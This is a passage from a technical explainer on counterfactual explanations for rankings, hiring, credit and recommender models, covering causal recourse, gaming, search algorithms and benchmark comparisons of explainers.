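For three candidates and two features, the edge of the stable zone is one straight line. In general, finding the edge means finding every smallest combination of changes that moves the item too far, and the number of combinations can grow very quickly with the number of features. Campbell and Moskovitch prove that no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every ranking function unless FP = #P. Roughly, FP = #P would mean that counting a problem's solutions is never much harder than an ordinary efficient calculation, which most computer scientists doubt.

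The proof turns a known counting problem into a ranking problem. The counting problem uses logical formulas made of alternatives, such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)". It is easy to find one way to make such a formula true but hard to count all the ways. A program that could efficiently find the edge of every stable zone could also do this counting efficiently.

They therefore estimate the zone by sampling. Their program tries random changes within the reasonable range and uses the smallest unstable ones to draw an approximate edge. It then tests new random changes inside that edge. In most of their experiments, they aimed to be 95% sure that at least 95% of the changes inside were stable.

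### Basketball players and computer science departments

In a case study of the 2023–24 NBA season, Campbell and Moskovitch trained a model to reproduce a sports website's top 100 players from five statistics, including points and rebounds. They let each statistic vary by about 5% of the largest difference between players. Nikola Jokić came first, but his stability was only 0.02 with zero tolerance and 0.36 with a tolerance of two places. He would have ranked second with, for example, 10 more points (he scored 2,085 that season), 3 fewer rebounds and about one fewer steal and block. The extra points are odd in a change that lowers his rank, though the other changes may explain the drop.

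Joel Embiid was unstable at every tolerance tested, and tiny changes took him out of the top ten. He had played only 39 games, against more than 70 for most other players, so his totals resembled those of much lower-ranked players. Campbell and Moskovitch conclude that the model had overfitted, meaning it had learned his particular numbers instead of a general pattern. The measure revealed this fault, but a reader given only a single what-if statement about Embiid might have taken his case for an ordinary close call.

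The other case study uses real computer science departments. Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign kept first and second place under every change tried, and all of the top ten had a stability of 1 with a tolerance of five places. But Georgia Tech, in fifth place, would have come eighth with one fewer systems publication, counted after dividing the credit for each paper among its authors.

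### What a recruiter could learn from margins

The explanation "Five more years would put Çelebi first" contains nothing about the contest between Muster and Tranh. Margins would show that Muster and Tranh are 2 points apart and that Çelebi is another 7 points behind Tranh. A recruiter could then see that a small error in Muster's CV, or a short salary negotiation, might change who comes first but is unlikely to lift Çelebi out of third place. The recruiter might also interview both Muster and Tranh, or choose between them on something the model leaves out.

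Local stability covers changes to the applications but not to the formula. If each year of experience counted for more than about 2.7 points instead of 2, Tranh would overtake Muster with no change to either CV. The margins for these two kinds of change can differ widely. Campbell and Moskovitch describe a list of ten items in which each beats the next by one point on every feature. No choice of positive weights can change that order, yet no item has a local stability above 0.08 for any tolerance that doesn't span the whole list.

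*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends that hiring software rank candidates only when the evidence separates them well enough, and otherwise ask for more information, show a tie or leave the decision to someone else. A dashboard that followed this advice could show Muster and Tranh tied for first, with Çelebi third.

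## Theory: why a statement true of a model can be false of the world

Çelebi could gain five years of experience and still not rank first, even if no rival's application changes. The what-if statement gives the model's output for Çelebi's record with only the years of experience changed, from 2 to 7. It doesn't cover how a real person would gain those years, or what else in the record would have changed by then.

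A predictive model learns which features are associated with what it predicts, whether or not one causes the other. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that screens visitors by predicting who has Covid. The model uses symptoms, so a visitor with a cough could take cough drops and get in while still just as infectious. The statement "without the cough, the model would have let you in" is still true of the model. But the model learned from people whose coughs reflected their health, so its predictions become unreliable for people who suppress the cough.

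Acting on a feature can therefore go wrong either because other features change with it or because the feature stops indicating what the model was built to predict.

### Çelebi's five years in a causal model

A structural causal model describes how variables affect one another, with an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and unrecorded background factors. The equations have a direction. More experience raises the salary a person expects, but asking for more money doesn't add experience. An action, or intervention, replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

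Suppose expected salary rises by €1,000 for each year of experience:

expected salary in thousands of euros = years of experience + background

The effect of five more years is then calculated in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the background from the facts. Çelebi has two years and asks for €48,000, so the background is 46. Action sets experience to 7. Prediction recalculates whatever depends on experience, so the expected salary becomes 7 + 46 = 53 and the score 60 + 14 − 53 = 21, not 26. Çelebi is still third, behind Tranh with 23 and Muster with 25. Each year now adds 2 points and takes 1 away, so Çelebi would need ten years more than the current two to come first, as nine would only tie with Muster.

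| Rise in expected salary per year of experience | Çelebi's score after five more years | Extra years needed for first place |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 26 | 5 |
| €1,000 | 21 | 10 |
| €1,500 | 18.5 | 19 |
| €2,000 | 16 | No number is enough |

The dashboard's statement matches the first row. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a loan applicant in the same position. The bank requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and the applicant's income exceeds spending by 0.5. An extra 0.5 of income would be enough if spending stayed the same. If the applicant spends a share α of any extra income, income has to rise by 1/(2(1 − α)), which is 1 unit when α is one half. If α is 1 or more, no rise in income is enough.

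Side effects can also reduce the change a person needs to make. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a bank that adds an applicant's salary to five times their savings and requires a total of at least $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved, so a counterfactual that changes only salary raises it by $25,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough to meet the requirement (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000).

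Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features a counterfactual names is guaranteed to produce the record it describes if, and only if, those features affect no others. Çelebi's other route to first place, asking for less than €39,000, meets this condition because experience doesn't depend on expected salary. The five-year route produces the described record only if Çelebi also keeps asking for €48,000 when people with seven years' experience would ask for €5,000 more. Keeping the request at €48,000 is a second action with its own cost, which the dashboard doesn't show.

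### From the nearest record to the cheapest action

Karimi and colleagues conclude that advice should come from a different calculation. Instead of the nearest record that gets the desired decision, they look for the cheapest set of actions that leads to such a record:

A* = the A that minimizes cost(A; x), subject to f(x_A) = y′

Here A is a set of actions, and x_A is the record that person x would have after taking them, computed by abduction, action and prediction. The search covers only feasible actions. Nobody can change their race, for instance, and a credit score changes only as a result of something else, such as higher savings.

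The researchers tested this on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated a risky customer, the nearest counterfactual was to be six years older. The action that required the least effort was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. By the researchers' measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected people, following the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than the least-effort action with one type of model and 65% more with another. These differences are real only if the causal equations are right, and the researchers estimated those by fitting straight lines to the data.

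The main difficulty with the proposal is that it requires the true causal graph (which variables affect which) and its equations, which Karimi and colleagues concede people rarely know. They answer that ignoring causes is also a causal assumption, because it assumes either that the features don't affect one another or that the rest can be held fixed without effort. This is a sound criticism of methods that ignore causes, but it doesn't supply the missing equations.

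Even more data may not show how a change would affect a particular person. Plečko and colleagues construct two causal models that would produce identical data in any survey or experiment but give the same person opposite results. To adapt their example, suppose a training course raises the average test score from 0 to 1, and the model accepts anyone who scores at least 1. In one world, people keep their position relative to the average, while in the other, the course reverses it. Someone who would score 0.5 without the course would score 1.5 with it in the first world and be accepted, but would still score 0.5 in the second and be rejected. A randomized experiment can't distinguish the two worlds because it measures each person's score either with the course or without it, never both.

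Observing the same people before and after they act would help, and Plečko and colleagues develop methods for such data. They also object that earlier causal methods hold a person's unobserved circumstances fixed. In one of their examples, a student scored 0 in an exam with a pass mark of 1, and attending office hours adds 1 point. If everything else is held fixed, the student is certain to pass the resit. But only ability carries over, while sleep and stress vary between attempts, so in their model the student has an even chance of passing. Çelebi's background value of 46 may likewise include a wish to find work quickly, which could disappear within five years.

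### What the advice leaves out

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists assumptions that must hold for a counterfactual to be useful as advice. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. A person who needs a higher income can change jobs, ask for a raise or work more hours. If the lender also counts length of employment, a new job raises income but resets length of employment, so the applicant may earn the required amount and still be refused. Waiting for a raise improves both, so a smaller raise than the stated one may be enough. An applicant who has read only about income may not know that length of employment matters. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Dourish and colleagues, 2021) describes a counterfactual, in planning terms,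 as giving the initial state and the goal but not the actions in between.

Another assumption is that the data can be used to judge which changes are comparable. Distances scaled to the data, like those that switched Çelebi's counterfactual between experience and salary, don't measure how hard a change would be for the applicant. That difficulty varies from person to person and depends on time. If six months of gruelling work would earn the raise needed for the loan, but six more months in the same job would also be enough, there is no point in pursuing the raise just to get the loan.

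Counterfactuals also don't account for the rest of a person's life. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in their current one just to get a loan. A lender could tailor its advice by collecting information about applicants' health, families and plans, but Barocas and colleagues point out that this would invade the privacy of the people whose autonomy the explanation was supposed to serve.

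The remaining assumption is that the model stays the same, responds steadily to changes in a feature, and has only two possible outcomes. Loans, for example, come with different interest rates, and a change that secures a high-interest loan may not help the applicant get a low-interest one. Lenders also routinely retrain their models. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise, which the company would have to keep even if its model had since changed.

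Barocas and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how often each assumption fails. At least two of the assumptions are doubtful in Çelebi's case, because five years is a long time for a model to stay the same, and "five more years of experience" could mean staying in the current job or moving to several others.

### Being accepted and being qualified

A promise would protect applicants, but it could force a company to make decisions it knows are wrong. If the hospital promised entry to anyone without a cough, it would have to admit infected visitors who took cough drops. König and colleagues therefore distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's output, from improvement, a change in the outcome the model is meant to predict. Taking cough drops is gaming because it brings acceptance without improvement.

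A causal model of the features doesn't prevent gaming. Cough drops reduce coughing, so the method of Karimi and colleagues could recommend them. König and colleagues add the target itself, such as infection or skill, to the causal model, then look for the easiest action after which the person is qualified with at least a chosen probability γ. Only actions on causes of the target can meet this condition. If the model remains accurate afterwards and accepts anyone whose predicted probability of being qualified exceeds t, the chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this minimum is 90%.

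One test simulated job applicants whose programming skill depended on factors such as a degree and experience. The model also used their activity on GitHub, a code-sharing website. This activity reflected skill but did not produce it.

| Method | What it looks for | Advice to rejected programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | The smallest change to the record that changes the output | Improve the GitHub profile |
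| Causal recourse | The cheapest action after which the model accepts | Improve the GitHub profile |
| Improvement-focused recourse | The cheapest action that probably makes the person qualified | Get a degree or gain experience |

Almost nobody who followed the advice in the first two rows became qualified. Other models with similar accuracy, trained on the same data, were also unlikely to accept them. People who followed the improvement-focused advice did nearly as well with the other models, but that advice takes more effort, since a degree takes far longer than a few additions to a profile. An employer could instead make its model rely less on features that are easy to game, but the model would be less accurate because such features are often good predictors.

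Gaming can also invalidate the advice that encouraged it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) notes that software can generate daily GitHub contributions automatically. If many applicants use it, GitHub activity no longer indicates skill, and a model retrained on their applications may give that activity no weight. In a test based on college admissions data, retraining cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactuals or causal recourse by nearly 80%, but did not change the rate for those who had followed improvement-focused advice. The researchers designed the test so that gaming was always easier than improving, so it shows how severe the problem can be but not how common it is.

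Even honest advice can stop working when people follow it. In one constructed example, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified. The rejected applicants have no degree and tend to lack the ability to work independently, so only about 18% of them would be qualified after getting a degree. Once these new graduates make up a fifth of the data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

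In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) train a model to account for how applicants react to it. In their simulations, applicants make the changes that raise their scores most for the effort, and the lender retrains the model in response. This model's advantage over one trained without regard to applicants' reactions grew as those reactions became stronger. However, the method assumes the causal graph is known, and the proof that retraining converges covers only reactions far weaker than those they simulated.

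Whether Çelebi would be gaming the score depends on what the employer uses it for. If it is meant to predict how well someone will do the job, asking for €38,000 raises the score without making Çelebi any better at the job. If it measures value for money, the lower salary demand is a real improvement. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup acknowledge that the target in hiring is often vague, and without a clear target their method cannot distinguish improvement from gaming.

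### What remains true of the model

Çelebi's original statement is still correct, because rerunning the formula gives 26, and checking that doesn't require a causal model. Wachter and colleagues based their definition on an idea from the theory of knowledge, that a belief is sensitive to a fact if the believer would give up the belief if the fact were different. A counterfactual identifies the inputs to which a model's output is sensitive in this sense.

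Contesting a decision, as in Kenji's case, requires only this narrow reading. König and colleagues (2022) concede that improvement-focused advice is not enough for that purpose, because it covers only real causes. They suggest also showing counterfactuals such as "with a different country of origin, your predicted Covid risk would have been lower".

Karimi and colleagues also want to keep counterfactuals for auditing models, but they would call them "contrastive" because computing them requires no causal knowledge. That name would invite a different confusion, because answers to "Why P rather than Q?" are also called contrastive.

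The narrow reading is not enough for every use. Advice on how to get a better result next time requires a prediction about the world. Experiments have also tested whether lay readers interpret what-if statements as causal claims.

Audits and advice also need different counterfactuals. A search for features that are easy to change will pass over race, and Barocas and colleagues warn that such a search could persuade people that a decision was within their control when it depended largely on something they cannot change. An auditor has to change race deliberately and rerun the model, but this test detects only direct use of the feature. The formula for the three candidates does not use gender, so changing a candidate's gender would never change a score. If career breaks leave women with fewer years of experience, the formula still ranks them lower, and tracing that effect back to gender requires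 a causal model.

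## Computational tests: how counterfactuals are generated

Çelebi's counterfactuals can be found with school algebra because the formula is known and has only two features. An auditor or applicant who faces a neural network with forty features needs a program to search for counterfactuals. Researchers usually judge the results by four properties. Two of them, validity and proximity (closeness to the original input), are already part of the standard definition. The other two are sparsity, which is how few features differ, and plausibility, which is how much the altered input resembles real data.

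These properties can conflict. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who is told that the bank would approve the loan if they were 140 years old. This counterfactual may be valid and changes only one feature, but nobody in the data is 140. Sparsity also doesn't measure the size of a change, so a raise of $200 and a raise of $10,000 both count as one changed feature. A computer can check all four properties without human readers, so these tests can cover many thousands of counterfactuals.

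### Gradient search

The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed combines the decision and the distance in one number, called a loss, which the program tries to make as small as possible. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, write it as

loss = λ(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's probability of the desired decision, d is the distance, and λ sets the weight of the decision relative to the distance. The program starts at the original input and calculates how the loss would change with a tiny change in each feature. It then shifts every feature slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps until the loss stops falling. This procedure is gradient descent, which programmers also use to train neural networks, except that training changes the model and keeps the data fixed.

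The choice of λ can decide whether the result is valid. Suppose the program's target is a score of 20 for Çelebi, rather than a probability of 1, and distance is measured with years divided by 3 and thousands of euros by 10. A salary cut of s thousand euros then gives a loss of λ(4 − s)² + s/10, which is smallest at s = 4 − 1/(20λ). With λ = 0.1, the program stops at a cut of €3,500, which gives a score of 19.5, so Çelebi is still rejected. With λ = 10, it stops €5 short of a €4,000 cut. Someone has to raise λ or set the target slightly past the threshold, and then check the result.

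A search that aims for a probability of 1, by contrast, may demand a larger change than the applicant needs, because classifiers typically approve at 0.5. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) points out this problem and uses a loss that stops penalizing the output once the probability reaches about 0.73.

Gradient descent works best when the model's output changes smoothly with its input, as a neural network's does. The output of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, changes in jumps, and tree-based models are often the most accurate for tables of data. A program can still estimate the slopes by submitting many slightly different inputs, but this is slow. Even with a neural network, the loss can have several low points. The program stops at whichever one it reaches, and the result may be invalid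 or far from the nearest counterfactual.

### Several different answers

Mothilal and colleagues' program, DiCE, returns a set of counterfactuals, so that at least one is more likely to suit the person. For k counterfactuals c₁ to c_k, it minimizes

average decision loss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × det(K)

The last term rewards variety. K is a table whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1/(1 + the distance between them), and det(K) is its determinant. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + distance)², which is 0 when they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

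For Çelebi, "two more years" and "€4,000 less" are 0.53 apart by DiCE's distance measure, which averages over the features. This gives the pair a diversity score of 0.57, compared with only 0.05 for "€4,000 less" and "€4,500 less". If λ₂ is large enough, the program selects the more diverse pair, even though two more years is a larger change than €4,500 less.

DiCE leaves sparsity out of the loss, because a count of changed features has no useful gradient, and undoes unnecessary changes after the search. Users can hold some features constant, limit their range, or give each feature a weight. Weights matter for categories such as education, where DiCE otherwise counts any change as 1, however difficult it is to make. Because the search ignores causal relationships, it can suggest a higher degree and a lower age together. Mothilal and colleagues filter out such results with causal rules.

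### Starting from a real case

NICE, a program by Brughmans and colleagues, generates counterfactuals without using gradients. It finds the most similar case in the training data that the model correctly put in the other class, then copies values from that case into the original input, one feature at a time, until the decision changes. At each step it tries every remaining feature and keeps the best one. The best feature is the one with the largest gain in score, either per feature or per unit of distance, and one version also takes plausibility into account. If no partial copy changes the decision, NICE returns the training case itself, which is a valid counterfactual.

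Suppose the three candidates are the data, and the employer was right to invite Muster and Tranh. Of the two, Muster's record is closer to Çelebi's. Copying his €47,000 gives Çelebi a score of 17, and copying his six years gives 24, so NICE returns "four more years". Two would be enough, but the program only uses values that occur in Muster's record. A simpler version returns Muster's whole record. That record is plausible because it belongs to a real applicant, but an employer could hardly show one applicant another's data.

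Brughmans and colleagues compared four versions of NICE with six other methods on 40 datasets, using a neural network and a random forest. All versions of NICE found a counterfactual for every input, while DiCE found one for 70% of inputs with the neural network and 63% with the random forest. For the neural network, the sparse version of NICE took about 15 milliseconds per explanation, while DiCE took more than two minutes. The speed comparison is unfair to DiCE because the researchers gave it no access to gradients, so that all methods would have the same information.

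The same test shows that plausible counterfactuals can be more likely to work on a different model. The researchers checked whether a counterfactual found for the neural network would also change the decision of the random forest trained on the same data. It did 94% of the time when NICE returned a real case, but only 68% of the time when NICE changed as few features as possible. Advice that asks an applicant for the fewest changes is therefore more likely to fail if the lender changes its model.

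### Proving that no change is enough

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treat classifiers that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, as the employer's does. Their program solves

minimize cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

where a is a change to the record, +1 is the desired decision and A(x) contains the changes this person could make. Someone first lists the allowed changes to each feature with their costs. Age may not change at all, for example, and "has a PhD" may only go from no to yes. An integer programming solver, a program for problems with discrete choices, then picks at most one change per feature so that the total passes the threshold at the lowest cost. It rules out whole groups of combinations without trying each one. In the researchers' credit-scoring experiments it took less than a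 tenth of a second.

The solver returns either the smallest allowed change or a proof that none exists. Suppose applications close tomorrow, so Çelebi can't gain experience, and a wage agreement rules out any salary below €45,000. The best possible score is 60 + 4 − 45 = 19, so no allowed change leads to an invitation. If a gradient search found no such change, that wouldn't prove that none exists.

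The proof depends on which changes the program allows. If the limits are too tight, the program will rule out changes that people could make, so Ustun and colleagues recommend loose ones. A model can then seem to give everyone a way to change their outcome, even if some people would have to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million, though the difficulty of such changes would make these cases easy to spot.

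| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, including DiCE | The slopes of the model's output, or many queries to estimate them | Nothing, so someone must check each result |
| NICE | The model's outputs and a set of real cases | A valid counterfactual, if a correctly classified case with the other decision exists |
| Integer programming | The weights of a linear model and a list of allowed changes | The cheapest allowed change, or proof that there is none |

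### Models that mislead the search

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest company could exploit the dips in the loss. They trained neural networks so that an auditor running an ordinary gradient search would find that two groups needed changes of similar size to reverse a decision. For members of one group, however, a small fixed alteration to the record before the search led to a counterfactual that required much less change. In one loan example, the alteration changed a man's age by half a year. The company could secretly make this alteration for people it favoured, and the auditor would find nothing wrong.

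One test used data on violent crime in US communities, with a low predicted risk as the desired output. Wachter and colleagues' search found counterfactuals at an average distance of 35.7 from the original input for mostly black communities and 35.3 for the others. After the alteration, the distance for the others fell to 1.8, about a twentieth. The alteration had less effect on DiCE and two further methods, and on all four methods with credit data, but it still reduced distances by a factor of between 1.8 and 4.5. The manipulated networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation.

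Adding random noise to the starting point reduced the advantage on the crime data to a factor of 1.2, though the network trained for that test was less accurate, at 75% instead of 81%. Searching over fewer features or using a smaller network also reduced the advantage. The attack requires the company to know which search the auditor will use, and the researchers tried it only on neural networks.

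They also called for searches that guarantee the best result. Integer programming does this for linear models by taking every allowed change into account, so it can't get stuck in a distant local minimum. But DiCE is still widely used. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) starts from DiCE's definition, and *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) uses DiCE as a baseline.

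### Rankings: changing the document or the query

In a ranking, the search for a counterfactual has to move an item across a cut-off that depends on the other items. *CREDENCE* does this for document search, using only the order the ranker returns.

In its main example, someone searches a collection of articles for "covid outbreak" and finds a fake news story in third place. The story claims that vaccines contain 5G tracking microchips. The user asks why it is among the top ten, and the program looks for sentences whose removal would push it out:

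1. It gives each sentence a point for every word that also appears in the query. The opening and closing sentences, which both mention "covid" and "outbreak", get two points each.
2. It removes one sentence at a time, starting with those that have the most points, and reruns the ranker after each removal. No single removal is enough.
3. It moves on to pairs, again in order of points. The opening and closing sentences have four points together, and without them the story falls to rank 11.

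The screen then shows the article with those two sentences crossed out. The program tries each sentence alone before it tries any pair, so no one-sentence explanation exists.

Removing whole sentences may still delete more than necessary, because a sentence contains many words. *CREDENCE* also lets users edit the text themselves, and replacing "covid" with "flu" and rewording "outbreak" pushed the same story out of the top ten without removing any sentences. The story apparently ranked high because it used the words of the query, which a reader who sees two whole sentences crossed out has to infer.

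The program can also change the query instead of the story, by adding words that are frequent in the story but rare in the other results. The story rises to second place with "covid outbreak 5G" and to first with "covid outbreak 5G microchip". The added words distinguish the story from the other results, whereas the crossed-out sentences show what it has in common with the query.

Finally, *CREDENCE* can present a similar document that ranked outside the top ten. For the fake story, it found a near copy that lacked the words "covid" and "outbreak". Like NICE's real cases, this document is plausible because it exists. But the reader has to find the relevant difference, and the two texts may differ in other ways.

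### Changing the item's qualities

*Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* presents CountER, a program that explains why a product is among a user's top K recommendations. It describes products by aspects such as screen, battery and price. Customer reviews provide two numbers for each aspect, how much the user cares about it and how well the product does on it. CountER then looks for the smallest reduction in quality that would remove the product from the list:

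minimize Σδ_a² + γ × (number of aspects changed), subject to s(Y + δ) ≤ s_(K+1)

Here Y lists the product's quality on each aspect, δ_a is the reduction in aspect a (zero or negative), s is the ranking score and s_(K+1) is the score of the first product below the list. The sum of squares measures proximity, the count measures sparsity, and γ sets the balance between them.

Gradient descent doesn't work well with a count of changed aspects or a condition that the product must drop out of the recommendations. CountER therefore replaces the count with the total size of the reductions, and the condition with a penalty that grows as the score rises above the target. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the product drops out, so the program checks each result and discards the failures. In tests on restaurant and product reviews, CountER explained 86% to 100% of recommendations when it could change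 several aspects, and 63% to 95% when it could change only one.

In the paper's example, a phone has a score of 42. The user's weights for screen, battery and price are 4, 5 and 3, and the phone's qualities on these are 4.5, 3 and 3. Screen contributes the most points (4 × 4.5 = 18), so an explanation based on contribution would be the screen. CountER selects the battery because it requires the smallest change. Lowering battery quality from 3 to 2.1 removes 4.5 points, enough for the phone to lose its recommendation. The same effect would require lowering screen quality by 1.125 or price quality by 1.5.

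When a model adds up weighted aspects, as in this example, the smallest single reduction is always to the aspect with the largest weight. This user would get "battery" as the explanation for almost any phone, including one with a poor battery. The explanation is true of the model, but it reflects the user's priorities more than the phone's qualities. CountER's experiments used a neural network, for which this rule need not hold exactly.

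Yu (2025), in *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations*, criticizes CountER with a similar example. Headphone A scores 42 and headphone B scores 40. CountER explains the recommendation of A by its comfort, because a small loss of comfort would put A below B. But B is more comfortable than A. A shopper who took comfort to be A's advantage over B would be wrong, even though the counterfactual is valid.

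### Asking why one item beats another

Yu's own program swaps qualities between two products and looks for the fewest swaps that reverse their order. If headphones A and B exchange prices, B comes out ahead, so price explains why A beats B. Comfort explains why A beats headphone C. If improving any quality raises the score, a quality on which A is worse can't explain A's lead on its own, because swapping it would only help A.

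Yu compared the two programs by necessity, which measures how often the recommended product drops out of the list when the aspects named in its explanation are set to zero for all products. On three sets of Amazon reviews, the product dropped out in 50% to 53% of cases for CountER and 73% to 77% for Yu's swapping method. CountER reduces aspects of one product while the other products stay the same, so a valid counterfactual can fail this test. The result favours Yu's method for readers who want to compare products, but doesn't show that CountER's statements were false.

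Varasteh and colleagues change the user's history instead of the products. They train a neural network to estimate how much each past item contributed to item T's lead over item C. They then remove the 10% of past items with the highest estimates, then 20%, and so on, until the order reverses. In their example, *Alien* ranks above *Braveheart* for a user whose history includes *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil*. Without those three films, *Braveheart* would rank higher.

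Most explanations were much longer. On the film-rating dataset MovieLens, the best version reversed the order for 80% of users with one recommender and 92% with another, but had to remove an average of 24 and 21 films respectively. Part of this length comes from the test. An average user in the data has rated about 95 films favourably, so each step removes nine or ten, even if three would be enough.

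Many explanations also relied on very popular items. When the researchers removed the most popular 15% of items from the histories the explainer could use, the share of Yahoo Music users with an explanation fell from more than 80% to about a quarter. They suspect that users would find an explanation odd if they had to imagine never having liked something that nearly everyone likes.

### Removing entries from a user's history

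Most research on recommenders addresses the simpler question of which past purchases or ratings put an item on the list. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* uses integer programming to find the fewest entries to remove so that at least k other items score as high as the item being explained. When the only requirement was that the item's score fall below the old cut-off, about 30% of the explained items stayed in the top k.

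The same paper measures plausibility by how likely the altered history would be among real users. For a film fan who gave *Pulp Fiction* four stars, a counterfactual with three stars is more plausible than one with a single star. Requiring plausibility again made explanations longer. On data from the review site Yelp, the average counterfactual removed 1.7 entries without a plausibility requirement. When the altered history had to be at least as likely as the median real one, the average rose to 4.2, and the program found no counterfactual for 14% of items. Half of the searches took 11 seconds or less, which is fast for such a difficult problem, though still slow for a web page.

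### Eleven explainers compared

Researchers had long tested such programs on different data and by different measures. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared eleven programs under common conditions in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, a paper for the information retrieval conference SIGIR. They used six recommenders, three that use one user's history and three that use the whole network of users and items. The datasets were Amazon Fashion with 1,275 users, MovieLens with 6,037 and Yahoo Music with 13,797. They left out CountER because the benchmark changes users' interactions with items, not the items' qualities.

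Some explainers only score the importance of each entry in a user's history. To test these, the researchers removed a tenth of the history at a time and recorded the share of steps at which the recommended item was still on the list. With a good explainer, the share is low when the entries it rates most important are removed first, and high when they are removed last. LXR, which trains a neural network in advance, scored 0.13 and 0.50 respectively for the top three films on MovieLens. On Amazon Fashion, where users have only five or six purchases each, LIME-RS scored 0.147 and 0.150, so its importance ratings made almost no difference.

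For other explainers, which name a definite set of changes, the benchmark counts the changes and measures effectiveness, the share of recommended items that drop off the list. When one explanation covers a whole list, the benchmark also uses a measure that gives more weight to higher-ranked items. Suppose two of the top three items drop off. Effectiveness is 0.67 whichever item remains, but the weighted measure is 0.53 if the remaining item was ranked first and 0.77 if it was ranked third.

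LightGCN, a recommender that uses the whole network, showed the clearest trade-off. The table shows the share of top-three items that dropped off the list and the average number of changes to the network.

| Explainer | Amazon Fashion | MovieLens | Yahoo Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREASE | 85%, 5 changes | 19%, 33 changes | 27%, 24 changes |
| UNR-Explainer | 58%, 2 changes | 19%, 1 change | 24%, 2 changes |
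| CF-GNNExplainer | 45%, 1 change | 37%, 5 changes | Out of memory |
| CLEAR | 63%, 9 changes | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| CF² | 54%, 25 changes | 55%, 62,125 changes | 53%, 19,813 changes |
| C2Explainer | 61%, 157 changes | 98%, 222,185 changes | Out of memory |

C2Explainer removed nearly every film from its list, but it made 222,185 changes to a dataset with 575,128 entries, too many for anyone to read. UNR-Explainer's one or two changes would fit in a sentence, but on the larger datasets they failed about four times out of five. Shorter explanations aren't always less effective, however. On Amazon Fashion, UNR-Explainer's explanations were far shorter than CF²'s and more effective.

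Some of the trade-off comes from how the programs decide when to stop. With a recommender that reads only the user's own history, LXR removed 81% of the MovieLens items from the list with 11 changes on average, while another program, ACCENT, removed 18% with one. LXR removes every history entry with an importance above 0.5, even when removing fewer would be enough. A low average can also make a program look better than it is. PRINCE averaged only 0.43 changes per item on Amazon Fashion because it proposed no change in more than half of the cases.

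The programs that search the whole network scaled poorly. CF² took an average of 16 minutes to explain one item on Yahoo Music and 28 minutes to explain a list of five. Once trained, LXR took a few thousandths of a second with its simpler recommender. Nguyen and colleagues ran everything on two NVIDIA T4 graphics processors, so a larger computer might avoid some of the memory failures, but it would not reduce the number of steps.

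The results also depended on the recommender. LXR did well with two of the three recommenders that read a single user's history, but LIME-RS beat it by a wide margin on the third. For most programs that score importance, items near the bottom of the list were easier to remove than the top item. This is expected, because lower items have a smaller lead over the items below the cut-off.

### Language models as rankers

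*CREDENCE* uses monoT5, a language model that scores one document at a time. Because the program uses only the resulting order, it could in principle also explain the rankings of an LLM that ranks a whole list at once, but this would take much more computation. For a 20-sentence article, the search tests up to 20 single sentences and 190 pairs, which takes 210 runs of the ranker. If each test used 20 shuffled lists to even out the effect of input order, explaining one document could take 4,200 runs.

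Language models raise a further problem if they learn in context, basing a decision partly on labelled examples supplied with the input. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* notes that DiCE and similar methods are designed for fixed trained models. If an employer's prompt includes past hiring decisions, replacing those examples can move the decision boundary without retraining the model. A counterfactual for such a system would have to specify the examples as well as the applicant's record.

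### A program in place of a reader

All these measures concern the model's output, and none measures what a person learns from an explanation. Mothilal and colleagues came closest by simulating a reader with a program. The program is given the original input and the counterfactuals, and predicts that any new case will get the same decision as the most similar of these examples. They found that it predicted the model's decisions near the original input about as well as LIME, a feature importance method that fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour there.

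A simulated reader given only "two more years" would compare each new applicant with two versions of Çelebi, one with two years of experience and one with four. It would predict an invitation for anyone with more than three years, at any salary. The employer's actual rule requires four years at Çelebi's salary and more at higher ones. More counterfactuals would improve the predictions. However, the test assumes that people extrapolate in this way, and Mothilal and colleagues say that their measures can't replace experiments with people.

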